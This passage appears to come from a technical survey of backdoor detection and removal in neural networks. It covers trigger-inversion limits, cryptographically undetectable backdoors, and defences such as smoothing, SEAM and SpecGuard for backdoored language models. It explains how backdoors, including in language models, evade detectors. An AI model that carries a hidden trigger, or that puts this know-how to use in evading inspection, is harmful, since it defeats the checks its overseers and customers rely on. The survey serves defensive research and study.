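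A competition in 2024 tested whether people could recognise recovered triggers. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet classifier and told the competitors about 12 of them. Some triggers were patches, some were textures applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar fur, and some were everyday objects, such as a fork. The TrojAI test team entered a method that recovers a trigger by gradient descent and then uses an image generator to make it look more natural. A hundred people tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

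| Kind of trigger | How often the attacker's trigger worked | People who recognised the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% to 98% | 17% to 92%, average 59% |
| Texture | 82% to 100% | 5% to 27%, average 12.5% |
| Everyday object | 31% to 43% | 3% to 88%, average 63% |

The texture triggers worked nearly every time, but people recognised them no more often than by chance. Three of the four object triggers were easy to recognise, although they worked less than half the time. In this test, recognition depended more on a trigger's form than on its success rate. The test measured reconstruction rather than detection, and the team had designed its method mainly for patches. Most other entries also did poorly on textures.

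### Gradients that lead nowhere

A model can have a small trigger even when its loss is almost flat around clean inputs. In the language models Yan and colleagues examined, training a backdoor for too long flattened the loss in this way and helped the backdoor evade DBS.

The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points. If one starting point in 100 is close enough for the gradient to help, 300 restarts will find the trigger with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%. If only one in a million is close enough, reaching the same probability takes about three million restarts. Reese and colleagues say that even in ordinary cases, the search often needs careful tuning to reach a meaningful pattern. A defender whose search finds nothing can't easily tell whether the search failed or the model is clean.

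### Backdoors without a target label

Trying each label in turn works only if the trigger sends most inputs to the same label. One of the road-sign backdoors in *BadNets* was designed to cause errors in general, so it had no such label. In a ten-label model, a trigger that spread its errors evenly would send about 11% of the pictures from other classes to any given label, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that sends 99% of them to one label. The defender could instead search for a change that causes any error, but universal perturbations do this to clean models too.

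With a language model that writes free text, the defender usually has to guess the attacker's target response before searching for the trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* describes earlier methods that search for a trigger producing the guessed response, and notes that none had been shown to recover the attacker's actual trigger. BAIT avoids the guess, but only when the target response is nearly the same every time.

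### Why every detector has to assume something

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a detector cannot avoid these gaps by making no assumptions about the trigger. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and changed nothing else, so the labels were still correct. Classifiers trained on the altered dataset then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

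They also give an example of a natural trigger, which required no change to the data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball". They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature that was already in the data. They argue this from examples but do not prove it.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues treat backdoor detection as a statistical test and prove that no detector can work without assumptions about the attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that this does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, where successful methods already exist.

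### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a customer can check about a model from an untrusted trainer. In its example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier, and the trainer then sells applicants a way to get approved by slightly changing their details.

Their definition compares the attacker's models with those from an honest training procedure. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one. Let $A$ be an inspection program that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient program satisfies

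$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ sets the level of security, and "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The left-hand side is the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so an efficient program that flags 90% of backdoored models must also flag almost 90% of clean ones.

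A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for programs that can only submit inputs and read the answers. It is white-box undetectable if it holds even for programs that receive a complete description of the model, including its weights.

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is a basic assumption of cryptography. Even with access to the weights, no efficient program can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so inversion would not recover the trigger. Someone who examines the weights might still notice that the backdoored model is unusual, so another kind of inspection might expose it.

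The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. They apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one theorem for networks that use cosine functions, assuming certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and a similar one for ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, under a different hardness assumption. The attacker can use the customer's own data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The researchers call these results a proof of concept because most networks train all their layers.

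These theorems still allow a search to find adversarial examples. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the cosine networks, someone without the attacker's secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. By the theorem, such a search must succeed about as often on honest networks, so its success is not evidence of tampering.

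### Deep networks with every weight visible

The 2022 theorems apply only to inspectors with limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues removed that limit and extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks. A network belongs to this class if it meets three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that reduces $n$ input numbers to a smaller number $m$, and training never changes it.
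- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

For every efficient training procedure that produces such networks, there is a backdoored version that produces almost the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between the two distributions, taking in every weight, is at most

$$d = \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big)$$

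where the notation leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. No test can have a detection rate that exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than $d$, however much computation it uses. If $d$ were 0.1, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models could catch at most 15% of backdoored ones.

The guarantee is strong only when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothes, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57. The researchers left the exact distance for such cases to later work.

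This backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while leaving the network's output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently produce such a pair of inputs. The limit on detection holds even without those assumptions. An attacker could use the backdoor to make a system treat two different inputs as a match, but inversion looks for triggers that force a target label, which this backdoor doesn't do.

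Ordinary classifiers generally don't meet the conditions. A ten-label classifier outputs only ten numbers, so it usually needs another compressing layer after the first, and that layer reduces some distances to zero. The demonstration therefore used a network that outputs embeddings. Bogdanov and colleagues report that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) addresses pretrained image classifiers, with a guarantee against inspectors with limited computing power.

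### Which attackers the results cover

| Result | Attacker | Same trigger for most inputs? | One target label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues' argument | Poisons the data, or uses a feature already in it | Roughly: any hat, or a tennis ball | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Trains the model or alters a finished one | No: the change depends on the input | No: the attacker chooses the answer each time |
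| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Trains the model | Yes | No: the trigger reverses a yes-or-no answer |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Trains the model | Yes | No: the output stays almost the same |

The white-box backdoors of 2022 are the closest to the kind that inversion is designed to find. In a two-label model, a trigger that reverses every answer sends all the inputs from one class to the other, so a defender could search for it one class at a time. For the networks it covers, the theorem shows that this search cannot reliably detect the backdoor.

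None of the undetectability theorems covers an attacker who can only poison the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoning would probably be detectable under their white-box definition, because existing defences can detect its traces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also notes that poisoning can leave recognisable patterns in a network's activations. It adds that earlier poisoning and supply-chain attacks of the kind it reviews had no formal guarantee of evading every efficient detector.

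Poisoning can plant only a rule that the network can learn from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that once a network has learned such a rule, there is no further computational barrier to reconstructing it. This claim is about what is possible in principle, so a gradient search with a few clean samples may still fail.

Detectors can still be useful against common backdoors despite the theorems. The theorems prove that an attacker *can* produce models that every efficient detector misses, not that attackers usually do. If a detector catches 90% of ordinary backdoors and 5% of attackers use an undetectable one, the detector still catches 85.5% of all backdoors. That share would fall if more attackers switched to undetectable backdoors, so the theorems matter most to a customer who has reason to fear a sophisticated supplier.

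### Acting without detecting a backdoor

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's output over many slightly altered copies of each input. Suppose a model outputs $-1$ everywhere except in a narrow region, where a backdoor makes it output $+1$. If that region takes up 5% of the area being averaged, the result is $0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 1 = -0.9$, so the backdoor barely changes the output.

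Averaging a model's outputs over nearby inputs provably neutralises any change to the input that is much smaller than the averaging distance, regardless of the model's internals. The averaged model stays accurate if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. However, an attacker who knows the distance can plan for a larger change, and increasing the distance makes the model less accurate.

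*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea that the answer for one input can sometimes be worked out from the answers for random others. If the correct answer were a linear function $f$, the defender could pick a random $r$ and compute

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The model would then receive only $x + r$ and $r$, and a trigger in $x$ would be unlikely to survive. The paper proves that a defender with query access alone can remove every backdoor from a model if the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that is mostly a sum of a few wave-like components. It also gives more efficient methods that protect individual inputs. The correct labels for real photographs may not have this structure.

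Other defenders retrain the model. SEAM, a method from TrojAI, first trains it on clean samples with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and any backdoor, and then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled samples. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. But retraining isn't guaranteed to work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent. A defender would probably notice that retraining had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

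TrojAI scored these methods on how much they reduced the attack success rate and how much accuracy they preserved:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

For clean models, only the second factor counts. In a June 2024 test on image classifiers, simply pruning weights left an attack success rate of 24% and scored 0.52. A method from SRI compares an input's activations with those of 300 reference images and corrects them where necessary. It left an attack success rate of 7% and scored 0.94. But its designers trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with patch backdoors, so it may do less well against triggers unlike those in its training set.

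Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. The methods in TrojAI reduced the danger, but defenders could not be certain that no backdoor remained. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on inputs while the model is running.

*SpecGuard* (2026) is a recent check of this kind for language models. To save time, some systems let a small draft model propose the next words, which the main model accepts or rejects. An active backdoor makes the main model write something the draft did not expect, so the acceptance rate drops. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of queries with a trigger looked normal. More would look normal if the backdoor worked only some of the time, but a trigger that fails to activate the backdoor does no harm. The problem is more serious if the draft model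 has learned the same backdoor, because it will then predict the attacker's response and the acceptance rate may not fall.
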